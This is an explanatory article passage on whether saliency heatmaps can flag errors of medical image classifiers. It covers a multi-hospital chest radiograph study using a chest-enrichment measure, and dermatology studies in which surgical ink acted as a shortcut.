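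Viviano and colleagues show that a developer can make a network's heatmaps look right without making the network reliable, or make it reliable without correcting its heatmaps. They don't claim that heatmaps and generalisation are never related, because their training sets were small (5,542 and 2,696 radiographs) and the associations reversed more sharply than they would between most real hospitals.

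### Heatmaps as an alarm for single predictions

A weaker claim for heatmaps is that they can warn of individual mistakes. Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) suggested this in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, after training 30 networks to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Two of the networks had the same AUROC, 85%, but only one correctly classified a photograph of a melanoma. The other classified it as a harmless mole with 99.6% confidence, and its heatmap highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. Young and colleagues proposed that a heatmap highlighting an irrelevant region could be a signal to ignore the prediction, though they did not think that one highlighting the lesion would justify trusting it.

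Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested both there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The test covered 25,554 radiographs and up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each combination of radiograph and finding.

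A network flags a finding if its score for that finding exceeds a threshold chosen at the training hospital. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so an alarm had many errors to detect.

To reduce each heatmap to a single number, Chapagai and colleagues outlined the chest and calculated the map's enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total that falls on the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}$$

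If 60% of the attribution falls on a chest that occupies 40% of the image, the enrichment is 60/40, or 1.5. An evenly bright map has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image keeps the result from changing just because some hospitals frame the chest more tightly than others. At each site, the chest outline contained, on average, at least 96% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased.

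They fixed three hypotheses before the analysis:

- H1: for the same finding, maps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- H2: maps of wrong flags are less concentrated on the chest than maps of correct flags.
- H3: adding enrichment to the network's own confidence makes it easier to detect errors at a new hospital.

The confidence measure in H3 combines the margin, which is the distance between the network's score and the threshold, with how much the output changes when the radiograph is mirrored.

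### Where the maps pointed

Before testing the hypotheses, Chapagai and colleagues compared the heatmaps with radiologists' markings. For 520 findings at Stanford, one group of radiologists had outlined the diseased area and another had marked the most representative point. The second group's points fell inside the outlines 88.8% of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside them 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer.

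Some findings are much easier for heatmaps to hit than others. At the training hospital, the convolutional network's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts, but these are large and near the middle of the image, so a map that always highlighted the centre might also do well. In Hanoi, the network's maps hit only 5.3% of the areas of pleural thickening, which affects the lining of the lungs.

The comparison also makes the maps look slightly worse than they are, because it includes findings that the network missed. The convolutional network's maps hit 54.1% of all of Stanford's outlined findings and 68.7% of those the network had flagged. The higher rate is still well below the radiologists', and a doctor who sees a map in the wrong place can't know whether the prediction is wrong or only the map.

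H1 was partly right. The convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and significantly more concentrated for none. There was no change when all findings were combined, because each hospital had a different mix of them. The transformer's maps became more concentrated in some cases and less in others. A hospital could therefore use enrichment to notice that its images differ in some way, but a change in enrichment alone would not show whether the predictions had become less reliable.

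### Right and wrong flags

The measure of success for H2 is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is 0.5 if the value contains no information about errors. The table shows it for Grad-CAM map enrichment and for the margin.

| Site | Convolutional network, enrichment | Convolutional network, margin | Transformer, enrichment | Transformer, margin |
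|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The margin is a modest guide to errors, but it was a better guide than enrichment everywhere. At the training hospital and at Stanford, the convolutional network's maps did not help identify errors, because they were concentrated on the chest for nearly every flag, right or wrong. Enrichment was below 1 in fewer than 3% of cases. About half to two thirds of these flags were wrong, but a radiologist looking for maps that clearly missed the chest would rarely have seen one.

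The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were almost evenly bright, so they may not have shown much about the network. Chapagai and colleagues therefore also computed LIME and SHAP maps for up to 500 radiographs per site. The enrichment of these maps was no better, between 0.470 and 0.544.

H3 failed too. Chapagai and colleagues fitted one error detector with enrichment and one without, using half of the training hospital's test patients, and applied both to the remaining decisions. Adding enrichment changed the detector's success by between −0.023 and +0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, they rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

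A hospital could instead use margin or enrichment to decide which flags to keep. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, choosing flags by enrichment slightly increased the percentage that were wrong, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

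The limit of 0.011 applies to a detector fitted at the training hospital. If a new hospital refits the detector on its own labelled cases, the limit is 0.024 for findings that the network flagged. For findings that the network failed to flag, refitting produced a real improvement at Stanford, of 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer.

When the convolutional network missed a finding, its map was usually more concentrated on the chest than when it correctly found nothing, which is the opposite of the expected warning sign. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these errors as near misses, where the evidence of disease was too weak to reach the threshold. At Stanford, the network recognised only 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4% at the training hospital. It still gave most patients with the condition higher scores than patients without it, so a new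 threshold would have helped more than a heatmap.

### Why the relation reversed

At the training hospital, among flags with similar confidence, those with heatmaps more concentrated on the chest were wrong slightly more often. The detector fitted there therefore gave enrichment, which measures this concentration, a small negative weight (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were correct more often, and a detector refitted there gave enrichment a weight of +0.348. Adding enrichment did the most harm in Hanoi because the original detector lowered the scores of flags that were more likely to be correct.

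"Reversed" may be too strong a word, since the relation at the training hospital was close to zero. The change in Hanoi is more certain, because LIME and SHAP maps of the convolutional network also showed it.

Much of it probably comes from the mix of findings. Suppose a network flags 100 enlarged hearts, all with an enrichment of 1.9, and 100 lung lesions, all with 1.5. Within either finding, enrichment then can't distinguish correct flags from wrong ones. The table shows what happens if the two hospitals differ only in how often the heart flags are correct.

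| | Correct heart flags | Correct lesion flags | Success of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Second hospital | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |

High enrichment seems to be a sign of error at the first hospital and of a correct answer at the second. The real data fit this explanation fairly well. Within single findings, the median success of the convolutional network's enrichment was 0.51 at the training hospital and 0.53 in Hanoi, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.484 and 0.618.

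The labels may also have contributed. The labels from Hanoi are the consensus of five radiologists, whereas a computer extracted the training hospital's labels from written reports. Some flags counted as wrong at the training hospital may therefore be real findings that the reports didn't mention. The heatmaps for those flags would look like the heatmaps for correct flags because the network was right.

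### The same evidence, rearranged

For many convolutional networks, there is a mathematical reason not to treat the map as a second opinion. The last layer of DenseNet-121 produces feature maps A_k on a grid of H × W cells. The network averages each feature map over all positions, multiplies the average by a weight w_kc for the class c, and adds up the results with a constant b_c. The class activation map applies the same weights before averaging:

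$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v)$$

The order of averaging and adding makes no difference, so the cells of this map always add up to a multiple of the class score z_c minus the constant:

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

For such a network, Grad-CAM gives the same map with the negative values removed and the rest divided by HW.

On a grid of four cells with a constant of zero, a map with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 gives a score of 1, and so does a map with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4. If the first cell lies over a lung and the last over a text marker, the network is equally confident in both cases. The map's total brightness gives the same information as the score, so the map adds only the location of the evidence.

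That information could have been useful, since enrichment depends only on position and was almost unrelated to the margin among flags. But strong false evidence for a disease usually lies in the chest, just like real evidence. The transformer doesn't average over positions in this way, and its maps were no better at revealing errors, so the identity can't fully explain the failure.

### What enrichment can't detect

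A map gets the same enrichment whether it highlights the diseased lung or the healthy one. Enrichment can also be high when the network relies on a shortcut inside the chest, such as a tube used to treat a collapsed lung. So the null result applies only to a coarse measure of plausibility. Comparing each map with the usual location of the finding might work better, though the low hit rates are not encouraging.

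Another reason small shortcuts outside the chest are hard to detect is that they change the enrichment only slightly. Suppose the chest fills half of the image and receives 80% of the attribution, so the enrichment is 1.6. If a text marker then draws 5% of the total attribution away from the chest, the enrichment falls to 1.5. At the training hospital, the median enrichment for the convolutional network's flags ranged from 1.44 for infiltration to 1.94 for enlarged hearts, so the marker's effect would be indistinguishable from the differences between findings.

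Chapagai and colleagues also did not show the maps to radiologists, who might notice a bright marker that hardly affects the enrichment. However, earlier user studies give mixed evidence on whether people reject a network after seeing such maps.

### Surgical ink on skin lesions

An earlier study did find that heat on the wrong region coincided with errors. Doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink before removing them. Winkler, Fink and colleagues' *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network on three sets of 130 lesions. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and led it to mistake more harmless moles for melanoma.

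In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) looked specifically for ink in photographs of skin lesions. Using a collection of 12,563 photographs, they trained one network to outline the ink and another to sort the lesions into seven classes. They then averaged the heatmap over the inked pixels of each photograph. To see whether this average predicted errors, they measured accuracy on the photographs whose average was below a limit, and repeated the measurement as they raised the limit step by step.

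For most classes, accuracy fell as the limit rose (Kendall's τ = −0.889), but for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, it rose (τ = 0.806). Pfau and colleagues conclude that the network treated ink as evidence for these two diagnoses. Ink would then help patients who had either condition and harm the others.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, partly because each limit includes all the photographs from the lower limits. The accuracies therefore change gradually, and a few steps in the same direction are enough for a high τ. The correlations also describe groups of photographs sorted using the true diagnosis, which a doctor using the network doesn't have. When Pfau and colleagues combined all the classes, some choices of heatmap and averaging no longer predicted errors.

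A doctor does know the predicted diagnosis, however. If the network predicts melanoma and the map is bright on the ink, the doctor has reason to recheck the prediction. Pfau and colleagues did not test this rule, but it follows from their explanation. It uses far more specific knowledge than enrichment does, because the doctor must know what the artefact is, where its outline lies, and which diagnosis it supports.

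Pfau and colleagues also tested the network by replacing everything except the ink with a uniform colour. It kept its original prediction for 52% of the photographs. A second network, trained on data in which ink was equally common in every class, switched to "other" for 79% of the photographs, which is a more sensible answer when the lesion is missing.

It is less clear why the first network associated ink with melanoma. Only 58% of the melanoma photographs in its collection had ink, compared with 74% of those of basal cell carcinoma, a more common skin cancer. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink may look like dark skin pigment. As with the eyeglasses in CelebA, the heatmaps could not show the reason.

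Chapagai and colleagues did not try the equivalent for radiographs. One could outline the laterality markers, compare the attribution on them across all of a hospital's images, and swap the markers between hospitals to see whether the predictions change. This would test whether the network as a whole relies on one named shortcut. Heatmaps might still work for that, even though enrichment failed to identify individual wrong predictions.
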